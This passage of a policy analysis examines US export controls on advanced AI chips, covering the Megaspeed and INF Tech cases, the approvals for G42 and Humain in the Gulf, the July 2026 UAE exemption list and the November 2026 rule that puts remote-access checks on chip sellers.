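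Even so, Commerce inspected Megaspeed although the company had no authorization. Investigators first had to notice suspicious activity, obtain sales records from Nvidia and work with Singaporean law enforcement. With an authorization, BIS would have had the company's customer list and its agreement to inspections before any chips arrived. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired a US law firm to review its compliance and count its chips. An authorized owner would have reported that count routinely.

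### The Indonesian data center and INF Tech

The second case is a data center in Indonesia that reportedly serves INF Tech, a company in Shanghai. INF Tech could use the chips there remotely, without any of them entering China. If the data center's owner and ultimate parent have their headquarters in Indonesia, the 2024 rules did not require a license for the purchase based on destination, whoever the tenant was. In that case, BIS could not have offered the owner a Data Center VEU or required it to report on INF Tech.

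Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the outcome would have depended on how many chips the owner bought. The small-purchase exception depended on where the owner was headquartered, so ordinary rental to a Chinese tenant did not by itself disqualify an Indonesian owner. BIS would have learned the owner's name and how much it had bought, but the purchase statement did not have to mention the tenant, INF Tech.

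A larger order would have needed a license or an authorization. With a license, BIS could have asked about the intended users and attached conditions to the sale. A national authorization would have required the owner to name INF Tech in its application and regular reports.

A US or allied company with a universal authorization could have served the same tenant, INF Tech, from its own Indonesian data center. The company would not have had to name the tenant in its application, but its regular report on current customers would have covered the tenant later. BIS would therefore have known less about the tenant before the chips arrived than if the data center's owner had been an Indonesian company with a national authorization.

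### How much computing power is at stake

The reported cases show that owners outside the large cloud companies can hold a great deal of computing power, though public figures allow only rough estimates. The estimates below assume that an installed H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and that each server has eight chips.

| Buyer | Reported figure | Rough equivalent | Main uncertainty |
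|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore | $3 billion in assets in 2024 | At most 75,000 H100s | How much of the money was in chips |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial, charged in Singapore | 917 servers, bought in 2024 and early 2025 | About 7,300 H100s | Which chips the servers contained, and where they went |

The figure for Megaspeed is an upper limit because its assets may have included cash, prepayments or goods it had not yet installed. The filings also show that it spent only about $845,000 in cash on investing activities in 2024, so it probably did not make large cash purchases of data-center equipment that year. Megaspeed has not disclosed how many chips it owns.

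Spending even a small part of those assets on chips would have brought the company under the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement. The yearly exception of about 1,700 H100s comes to $68 million at $40,000 each, or just over 2 percent of $3 billion. The 917 servers would have held about 15 percent of the chips that unauthorized buyers in Singapore could have licensed over three years. Buyers of this size were large enough for BIS to license individually, and the 2024 program could not reach them in Singapore.

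Two cases in one country cannot establish what share of the world's AI chips belongs to owners other than the hyperscalers. Megaspeed may be far larger than most of its competitors, so multiplying its holdings by the number of regional cloud companies would give a misleading total. A useful estimate would count chips by owner and separately record where they are and who rents them. Megaspeed's chips could be counted under Singapore by owner and under Malaysia by location. If a hyperscaler rented chips from a smaller company, a count by user would assign them to the hyperscaler, even though BIS would have had to approve the smaller company as their owner.

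The AI Diffusion Rule's paperwork would have given BIS some of these data. It would mainly have missed US owners without an authorization, allied owners below the reporting threshold, and chips installed before 2025 by companies that never applied.

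## Approval of named buyers in the Gulf

After BIS stopped applying the AI Diffusion Rule, it still decided which owners in the Gulf could buy advanced AI chips, because the October 2023 license requirement covered the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration negotiated with the two governments and then approved a small number of companies by name, rather than continuing to approve owners through a general program.

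### The May 2025 agreements and the November licenses

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, his administration announced the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the two countries and committed to building an AI data center in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest outside the United States.

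Particle.news' *Trump Finalizes AI Export Deals with Gulf States* gives more exact figures, but it is a weaker source because Particle.news is a news aggregator. It reports up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year for the Emirates, and 18,000 for the Saudi company Humain. If the first figure is right, the Emirates could import more chips in one year than the 320,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single national holder own there in 2027, though several companies would presumably share the imports. The main Emirati buyer was to be G42, a state-backed AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* concluded that G42 would receive "vastly more computing power" than the rule would have allowed.

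Chip sales under the agreements still required licenses. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that officials who disliked the deals could still delay the licenses or add security and monitoring conditions. Commerce announced on November 19, 2025, that it had approved chip sales to G42 and Humain (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

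The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, all buyers without authorization in a country would have shared a limit of about 50,000 H100s over three years. G42's approval alone exceeds that limit, since a GB300 is equivalent to well over 1.43 H100s.

Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Commerce did not list these requirements but wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests some details were still open when it announced the approvals. The public learned the names of the buyers and the maximum number of chips, but not what the companies had to report, how often, or whether they had to name their customers.

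Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* gives G42's account of the safeguards. It describes a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, which G42 developed and which Commerce and BIS guidelines reportedly cover. The Commerce Department's statement does not mention the system.

An earlier deal gives some idea of what the conditions might contain. When the Biden administration let Microsoft supply advanced AI technology to the Emirates in 2024, it required G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms, according to *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, from the Washington think tank CEPA. In 2025, CEPA doubted that the new administration would impose similar rules or that BIS had the staff to enforce them. The November statement shows that Commerce imposed some rules, but not whether they were similar.

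The terms of the G42 and Humain licenses were private, and BIS did not plan to publish its approval letters to data centers under the 2024 program either. But no minimum duties were public for G42 and Humain, as they were for approved owners under the 2024 rule.

### The July 2026 list

Saudi buyers still needed individual licenses, but BIS went further for the Emirates. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, and was printed in the Federal Register on July 14, moved the country from Country Group D:4 to A:5, a group of close US partners.

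Under the license requirement as BIS was then enforcing it, this move would have freed most buyers in the Emirates from needing a license for advanced AI chips. BIS kept the requirement in place for the country anyway and exempted these buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
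- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which runs data centers and cloud services, until April 6, 2027
- any other commercial company that the Secretary of Commerce approves later

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrected some press coverage that had described AI hardware as license-free for the Emirates as a whole. The Abu Dhabi company from the earlier example isn't on the list, so its suppliers would still have needed to apply for licenses.

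The exemption applies only when the final recipient and all end users of the chips are on the list. Other parties to the sale need no approval, so G42 could buy through a distributor in Singapore. But if G42 resold 500 servers to an unlisted Emirati bank, the bank would be an end user and the sale would need a license.

BIS did not explain in the rule how this test applies to a bank that only rents computing time from G42. The bank probably would not have counted as an end user, because the agency had long held that renting out a chip does not move a controlled item. If so, the list controls who holds the chips, and G42 can choose its tenants unless another rule or agreement restricts it.

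The exemption's legal basis was also odd at first. Entry 3A090 on the control list covers the most powerful chips in 3A090.a and a less powerful tier in 3A090.b. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, BIS wrote the exemption into the license requirement only for 3A090.b. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement was still in the regulations, and BIS stated in the preamble that it would not enforce it against approved buyers. G42's access to those chips therefore depended partly on BIS's promise not to enforce a requirement it had already abandoned for most of the world.

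BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, but did not put the firm on the approved list. MGX's suppliers would still have to apply for licenses, and BIS could attach conditions to each one.

### How another company could join the list

The Abu Dhabi company could ask BIS for approval by requesting an advisory opinion, a written answer from the agency to a company's question. The Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS would then notify the company within five days and, if it was approved, start the process of adding it to the list.

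In 2024, the Defense and Energy Departments could each veto an application. They have no stated role under the July 2026 rule, and the Secretary of Commerce must consult the other two officials but doesn't need their agreement. This makes a quick decision easier, but the Secretary no longer has to convince officials who might see the risks differently.

The one general standard BIS published for these decisions is US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". An analysis in the National Law Review calls the process "undefined" because BIS's only guidance on what a request must contain was a reference to a section of the EAR that does not address such requests. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* also calls the details "thin".

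A company could respond to this by sending as much information as it would have sent in 2024, including its customer list, or by sending a short letter and waiting for questions. The rule gives little basis for predicting which would work better.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), a copy of the list checked on August 26, still includes only two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. The rule had taken effect less than seven weeks earlier, so this is little evidence of how willing BIS is to add others.

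### What it would mean to become a US company

BIS approved G42 and Core42 for only 270 days. According to the preamble, if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply through the advisory-opinion process to keep their status. BIS did not define "U.S. companies" in the rule.

The phrase also does not appear in the list, which is the part with legal force. Under a note in the list, the two approvals expire automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Even if G42 met whatever test BIS had in mind, BIS would apparently still have to act before the deadline. It could extend G42's entry or move the company to the table of US-headquartered companies, where approvals have no expiry date.

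EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control lawyers had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could satisfy it. The possibilities differ greatly in what they would change:

| Possible meaning | What G42 would do | Effect on control of the company |
|---|---|---|
| US incorporation | Register in a US state | Little, if the Emirati owners keep their shares |
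| US headquarters | Move its head office | Depends on who owns and directs it afterwards |
| US ownership | Sell a majority stake to a US company | Large |
| A separate US unit | Put its sensitive operations under US control, with their own board | Large for those operations, small for the rest |

The headquarters reading fits the rest of the rule best, because BIS describes the eight approved American companies as "U.S.-headquartered". But BIS used different words for G42, possibly to leave itself room to negotiate. Incorporation alone would do little for security, since the same people could still decide where the chips went and who used them.

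Selling control to a US buyer would make G42's "sovereign AI" much harder to market. The term means computing power that a foreign government can rent while keeping legal and political control over its data, but as EnterpriseAM points out, US law enforcement with a warrant can reach data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, but named no US buyer. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all applicable requirements.

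However, G42 can keep its access without becoming an American company. It can apply like any other company, and the Secretary of Commerce can approve it again for as long as he chooses.

### The list beside the 2024 program

The table compares the published terms of the two systems. It also includes the November 2025 licenses and the May 2025 framework where they are the only known source of a safeguard.

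| Feature | Data Center VEU, October 2024 | Emirati list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Several, including compliance record and ability to prevent diversion and misuse of computing power | US national security and foreign policy interests, including compliance capabilities and record |
| Application contents | Detailed list covering ownership, sites, security and suppliers | No contents specified for these requests |
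| Customer list | In the application and the regular reports | None in the rule |
| Reports from the owner | Every six months | None in the rule; unspecified reporting under the November 2025 licenses |
| Inspections | Owner agrees in advance to on-site reviews | None in the rule; BIS has an export control officer in the country |
| Quantity limit | None in the rule; BIS could set one for each company | None in the rule; 35,000 GB300 equivalents under G42's November 2025 approval |
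| Host-government assurances | BIS could seek them before approval | Emirati commitments under the May 2025 framework and on export controls |
| Ending an approval | Majority vote of the four-department committee | Automatic expiry for G42 and Core42; no stated procedure for the others |

The rule contains the names of the approved holders, the test for end users and the expiry date. BIS also said that approval does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR.

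Other safeguards, such as the detailed conditions of the November 2025 licenses, depend on documents outside the rule. BIS did not mention those licenses in July, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 must meet the same security and reporting requirements for chips it now receives without a license. The rule doesn't require it to, though a separate agreement could.

The new approach may be stronger only in its host-government assurances. The two governments negotiated first, so applicants do not have to wait for those talks, as they might have in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) refers to an Emirati commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of US technology, and to a promise of matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. But the agency did not specify in the rule or the announcement what would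 happen if the Emirates broke either promise.

The rule requires nothing equivalent to the 2024 program's customer reports. BIS could presumably still use ordinary export filings to track chips shipped from the United States, but those filings would show who received the chips, not who rented them. The 2024 application also asked companies about their relationships with militaries. In July 2026, BIS exempted the Emirati armed forces themselves, and the rule does not require them to report how they use the chips.

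### Speed, leverage and secrecy

The simplest argument for the list is that it speeds up delivery. Licenses can take months to obtain, as The Jerusalem Post noted, while an approved buyer can order as soon as it has the money and the supplier has the chips. BIS expected the whole rule, which also covers many other goods, to remove about 50 license applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. Shorter waits on very large orders could be worth far more. Still, the Data Center VEU would also have let owners receive repeated shipments after one approval, so BIS could speed up delivery without dropping reports or customer lists.

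The government's case also rests on trust in the buyer. BIS cited the Emirates' export control system and their military cooperation with the United States, including during the war with Iran. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the rule as good for security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate. Core42 benefits directly from the rule, so his judgment is not independent evidence.

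After the November approvals, Soliman (2026) argued in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that codifying US security standards encourages emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. This could happen if other governments see that meeting the standards brings access to chips. But a company in Kenya or Kazakhstan can't prepare to meet conditions that Commerce has described only as "rigorous".

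The expiry date gives Washington a kind of leverage that the 2024 program lacked, because G42's approval ends unless BIS acts, with no vote needed to revoke it. EnterpriseAM suggests the administration could use the deadline to respond to security concerns, bargain over Emirati investment or seek a stake in the company. The last two uses have little to do with how well G42 guards its chips.

This leverage also weakens as deliveries continue. BIS's rule sets no limit on how many chips G42 may receive before April 2027, and the company could keep running them after its approval lapsed. The Emirates also have leverage as major investors in American AI companies. G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the US private equity firm Silver Lake, so a threat to cut off G42 would also threaten American investors.

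Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) objected in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it was unclear what the United States had received in return. The promise of matching investments partly answers this, but BIS gave no amount or schedule for them in its announcement. Without those details or the security conditions, outsiders cannot judge whether the administration made a good bargain.

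BIS's treatment of MGX also raised concern about a possible conflict of interest. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. The business connection does not prove that BIS was influenced, but BIS gave no reason in the rule for favoring MGX over other Emirati companies, so readers could not check the decision against a published standard.

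The November 2026 rule kept a license requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for preapproved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But the rule also added a control on remote access by Chinese and other D:5 customers. BIS placed that control in part 744, and approval on the July list did not override part 744. G42 and Core42 will therefore have to consider at least some of their remote customers before they receive more chips, unless the November rule exempts them.

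## Checking a data center's customers through the chip seller

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made chip sellers responsible for finding out whether a data center serves Chinese companies. This added control does not depend on an approved owner or a list of named buyers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that created it, also removed the AI Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so companies had to comply as soon as it took effect on November 19, although BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027.

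### What triggers the license requirement

A seller needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. Restricted companies here are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. An H100 has roughly 15,800 TPP, so it takes about 760 of them to exceed the limit.

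The rule applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States if the customer or its parent has its headquarters in a country under a US arms embargo. It covers a site in Norway that serves a Chinese company, but not a site in Virginia, because a sale inside the United States is not an export. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mistakenly described the rule as applying to data centers located in the embargoed countries.

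The limit is fixed in TPP, so it allows fewer chips as chips get faster. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced models. TPP measures chip speed, not how long a customer uses the chips. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the limit, while one that rents 800 for a weekend would apparently exceed it.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule's small-purchase exception was more than twice as high. The two aren't directly comparable, because the exception limited a buyer's purchases in a year and the new threshold applies to customers' use of someone else's chips. But the threshold is low for training. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 759 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in a year. A customer that stayed under the limit would need more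 than ten years at one data center to reach 10^26, where the AI Diffusion Rule began to restrict training.

It is less clear whether BIS adds different customers' access together. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that restricted companies receive at a data center. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises operators to track the total for each customer group. A data center that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies exceeds the limit on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's. A cautious operator would add the two companies' access together.

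BIS also described a separate limit, which it said had always applied. An older control requires a license to supply these chips "for an entity" that is a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads this to include a restricted company that buys the chips indirectly or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. A site with 200 H100s could therefore need a license because a Chinese company rents 120 of them, even though that is far below 12 million TPP.

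On this reading, the supplier of the Indonesian data center that reportedly serves INF Tech needed a license all along if INF Tech used most of the center's computing power. BIS advised companies that had violated the older control to disclose the violations voluntarily. Nvidia was already applying a similar limit, having told data-center operators earlier in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

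### One customer at two sites

Suppose a European cloud company runs 3,000 H100s in Frankfurt and 2,000 in Warsaw. Chips for Germany and Poland need no license based on destination, so only the customer control matters. One customer is the German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker, which rents 500 chips in Frankfurt and 400 in Warsaw. The cloud company now orders 1,000 more chips for Frankfurt, all for a German bank.

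BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are separate sites with a physical or digital connection that lets them share resources and workloads as a single whole. The result depends on how the company runs its two sites:

| Arrangement | TPP available to the carmaker | License needed for the new order? |
|---|---|---|
| Sites run independently | 7.9 million in Frankfurt, 6.3 million in Warsaw | No |
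| Sites linked | 14.2 million | Yes |
| Sites linked, with the carmaker cut to 250 chips in Warsaw | 11.9 million | No |

In the second case, the bank's chips need a license even though the carmaker will never use them. As the law firms describe the wording, the requirement depends on what the data center provides to restricted companies, not on which customer will use the shipment. The cloud company therefore has a strong reason to cut the carmaker's allocation by 150 chips instead of waiting for a license.

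Cloud companies often let customers move work between sites, so many will need to know what counts as a link. Katten treats sites as linked if they balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". It is less clear whether a Warsaw site that only stores backup copies for one in Frankfurt would count.

National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will review these applications case by case and that no license exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise. In the earlier example, the Abu Dhabi company's suppliers already need licenses under the destination requirement for the Emirates, and BIS presumes approval. If the Chinese carmaker's office there rented 800 H100s, the suppliers would also face case-by-case review under the customer control.

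### Customers behind the customer

The control covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explained in the preamble that this includes computing power provided to a customer from elsewhere that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in such training or provides models to it.

In the earlier example, a small software firm in Dubai resold its computing time to a laboratory in Shenzhen. Under the November rule, a server maker that knows about this arrangement needs a license if the computing power exceeds the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that suppliers and operators may need to learn about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to that information.

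The phrase about providing models could apply much more broadly. Suppose a French AI developer rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to train a general-purpose model and later licenses it to the Paris office of a Chinese retailer. The wording seems to cover this license, even if the retailer is one client among hundreds and had nothing to do with the training. BIS may not have meant to cover such ordinary sales, but a server maker deciding whether to ship to Frankfurt would have to guess whether it did.

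### What the seller must find out

The seller must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and be able to show it to BIS. The information must cover whether persons from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller then needs a license.

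"Knowledge" in the EAR already included awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day notes. The presumption removes a remaining advantage of not asking, because a seller can no longer defend a sale by saying the data center told it nothing. The seller may still be able to overcome the presumption. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a refusal as a "red flag" that the seller must resolve before going ahead, perhaps with evidence from another source.

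The question about ownership covers more companies than the license requirement, which depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The wording that Holland & Knight quotes gives no minimum stake, whereas Commerce's January 2024 proposal for cloud companies used 25 percent. A data center might therefore have to name a German start-up with a small Chinese investor in its answers, even though renting to that start-up would not require a license.

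These duties still apply when a chip is put into a foreign-made server. The EAR normally exempt some foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled US content, but a seller that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on that exemption here.

The quality of the checks depends on what a data center operator that wants chips tells a company that wants to sell them. Fear of penalties gives the seller a reason to be careful, and a large chipmaker can insist on answers that a small distributor couldn't get. However, a seller usually cannot see who is logging in to a data center. It can review the operator's procedures and ownership records, but it may have to accept the operator's word on how many chips each customer uses.

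### Changes after delivery

What matters is what the seller knows at the time of the transaction, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If the carmaker rents only 300 chips when the order ships and asks for 600 more a year later, the server maker has not broken the rule by shipping. But the cloud company must get a license before it provides the extra computing power. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner.

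This duty also covers chips that a data center installed before the rule existed, and operators that had no part in importing them. When a seller ships without a license, it must tell the recipient that such a change will need authorization.

BIS does not automatically learn of a change in a data center's customers. The operator might apply for a license, as it should, or a former employee might report the change. Otherwise, BIS's best chance of finding out may come when the operator orders more chips and the next seller asks about its customers. An operator that has all the chips it needs can go years without being asked.

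Data centers that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. Counting from November 19, this period ends on February 17, 2027. Tom's Hardware mistook it for a delay before the new requirements took effect. The only other relief was for shipments already on their way, which had 30 days to finish under the old terms.

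BIS did not define "significant" for these existing arrangements. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the word to include anything above 12 million TPP. More fundamentally, WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. A cloud company that has kept the same chips and customers since before the rule has not exported anything or changed how anyone uses the chips. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), operators without a license may "face future export restrictions", so BIS may be relying mainly on operators' need for more chips.

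### The exemption for recommender systems

Restricted companies can use any amount of computing power without triggering the license requirement if they use it only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to decide what each visitor sees. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

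To use the exemption, the seller must file a report with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to Katten, the report includes the customer, the TPP provided and the checks performed. BIS will therefore learn more about a Chinese shopping company that uses 5,000 chips for recommendations than about a Chinese laboratory that stays just under the limit. BIS links to filing instructions on its web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* and warns that they may change.

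The exemption is hard to check because the same chips can both rank videos and train language models. A seller would have to rely on the customer's statement or on technical evidence from the data center. The rule is also inconsistent about existing arrangements. Katten points out that the preamble gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a license, while the regulations exempt them.

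### A license for five more countries

BIS separately required a license for advanced AI chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. It said these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

This closes much of the gap that Megaspeed's growth exposed. In the earlier example, the Johor company's suppliers now need licenses, so BIS can ask about the company's tenants and attach conditions. The company cannot earn a standing approval by agreeing to reporting and inspections, because BIS removed the program that offered one.

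BIS will review these applications case by case. According to National Law Review, the agency will consider US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. A buyer in Singapore therefore has a less favorable starting point than one in Saudi Arabia, where BIS presumes approval.

No license is needed under this requirement if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The seller must instead report to BIS by the first business day of the month after the transaction. It has to give:

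- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the control-list classification, product name and stock number
- the TPP, quantity and date

These reports would reach BIS much sooner than the 2024 program's six-monthly reports, and would come from the seller instead of the owner. But the list does not expressly include customers that rent the chips. If BIS does not count renters as end users, it will know that an American company installed 20,000 chips in Malaysia but not who uses them. The customer control still applies to that company, because BIS did not exempt data centers that US companies operate.

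BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter export controls. Malaysia's trade minister had said the previous week that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. If Malaysia collects and shares that information, it could fill some of the gaps in the American seller's report.

### Seller checks beside advance approval

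Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export license exception expanded* describes the 2024 program as letting data centers meet its requirements "up front" and then receive repeated shipments. The November 2026 customer control has no equivalent approval. A data center with no restricted customers doesn't need such approval, but must satisfy each new seller.

| | Data Center VEU, October 2024 | Customer control, November 2026 |
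|---|---|---|
| Who checks the customers | The owner names them and BIS reviews the list | The data center checks them and the seller reviews its checks |
| When | Before approval, then every six months | Before a sale, and when a customer's use changes |
| What BIS receives | Application, inventory and customer lists | License applications above the limit, and reports on exempt recommender systems |
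| Security | Plans for buildings, networks and staff | No general standard |
| Where it applies | Countries that needed a license, outside D:5 | All countries outside the United States |
| Which uses | All, though only in general terms | Computing power provided to or for restricted companies |

The new control's clearest advantage is its reach. An owner cannot avoid it by moving from Riyadh to Warsaw, and the seller's questions cover more data centers than BIS could approve one by one.

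BIS gives up most of the information in return. Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected cloud companies. Each company provides about 11 million TPP, so none exceeds the limit, although the laboratory has 7,000 chips in all. Under the November rule, nobody routinely sees that total, because each seller sees only its own buyer. BIS could have added it up from customer lists. The ten groups of chips would be harder to combine for one large training run, but the laboratory could still use them to run finished models or train several smaller ones.

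The control would also not catch poor locks and weak passwords at a data center whose known customers were acceptable. Someone who steals a customer's login details could use the chips without appearing in the data center's records.

Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires some sellers to pass on more information. Anyone applying to sell Nvidia H200s or similar chips to China must describe the buyer's customer checks and list intended remote users connected to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS can collect this information because every sale under the rule needs a license application. A sale to a buyer in Frankfurt with no known restricted use needs no application, so the seller has nothing to attach such a list to and keeps the records itself.

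The customer control has little effect on owners that train their own models. A Norwegian company that buys 10,000 H100s for its own research has no outside customers to check. If it also has no restricted parent, its seller needs no license under this control, however large or dangerous the model may be. Other end-use controls still apply, for example if the seller knows the chips will support a prohibited weapons program.

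It is unclear how the rules would apply if the Norwegian company later provided its model to a company in Shanghai. The preamble wording that Holland & Knight quotes describes a data center giving remote access to a customer that then provides models to a restricted company. An owner using its own chips would not ordinarily be called its own customer, but BIS could argue that the computing power was still "for" the Shanghai company. BIS also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so that control would not stop the owner from sending the finished model to China.

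The destination requirement partly fills this gap in the five newly covered countries. A Malaysian laboratory needs a license whether it rents out its chips or trains its own models on them, and BIS can set conditions on the laboratory's own use. An American laboratory in Malaysia is exempt, and the monthly report would show how many chips it received but not what it trained.

### Legal authority and first reactions

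BIS has long had the power to require a license because of how a buyer will use an item. When a seller ships chips to Frankfurt knowing that a Chinese company will rent them, the shipment gives BIS an export to regulate. BIS's authority is less certain when an operator gives a new customer access to chips it already has. To regulate that access, BIS must treat a change in who uses the chips remotely as a transfer of the chips, although it had long advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR.

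WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of the EAR, supports every part of the rule. It notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services, apparently because BIS believed it needed new authority. That support counts against BIS now, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacks the authority, since an agency may ask for a clearer law while believing that it can already act.

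BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats remote access as a form of diversion that can raise the same concerns as shipping the chips to China. BIS might also rely on a provision it cited in the January H200 rule. That provision allows "any other action necessary to carry out" the 2018 law unless another law prohibits it. It is harder to settle whether a change of remote customer is a "transfer".

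According to Johnson, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the same law to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. Cloud companies might have pointed out some of the undefined terms earlier if they had been able to comment on a draft. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its drafting. WilmerHale sees this as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue it.

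According to VOA, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said the measures violated understandings between the two countries. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had used for years. Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, linked its timing to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before.

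The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-January 2026, by an overwhelming majority according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). It had not become law by November 18, according to WilmerHale. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

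## Whether licensing owners favored the largest cloud companies

Two days after BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, called it "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers. Regulatory capture usually means that companies have shaped a rule to their own benefit, and nothing on the public record establishes that these three did. Several of the rule's provisions could still have favored large companies, each in a different way, even if no one had asked for them.

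Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle already controlled about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2024 and now control about two-thirds, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI chips. The authorizations probably did not cause that rise, since no data center is publicly known to have held one.

### What the companies wanted

Oracle attacked the rule before BIS published it, when its executive vice president, Glueck (2025), responded to a leaked draft in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. He wrote that the rule's supporters in government claimed to be protecting American hyperscalers from global competition, and replied that "we don't need a ride". He named none of these supporters and opposed the rule himself, so his account is weak evidence of what officials intended. A month later, in *America Last*, Glueck (2025) asked the government to withdraw the rule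 and start again with a proposal open for comment.

Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, from February 2025, supported the security standards for data centers and the restrictions on how customers could use AI services, but not the limits on quantity. This would have suited Microsoft, which could afford to meet the standards and would have been free to grow abroad, while smaller rivals would still have had to pay to meet them.

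NVIDIA accused the government of "attempting to rig market outcomes and stifle competition". The company gains from having as many buyers as possible. Some of its largest customers design their own AI chips, which gives it a further reason to want smaller cloud companies to do well.

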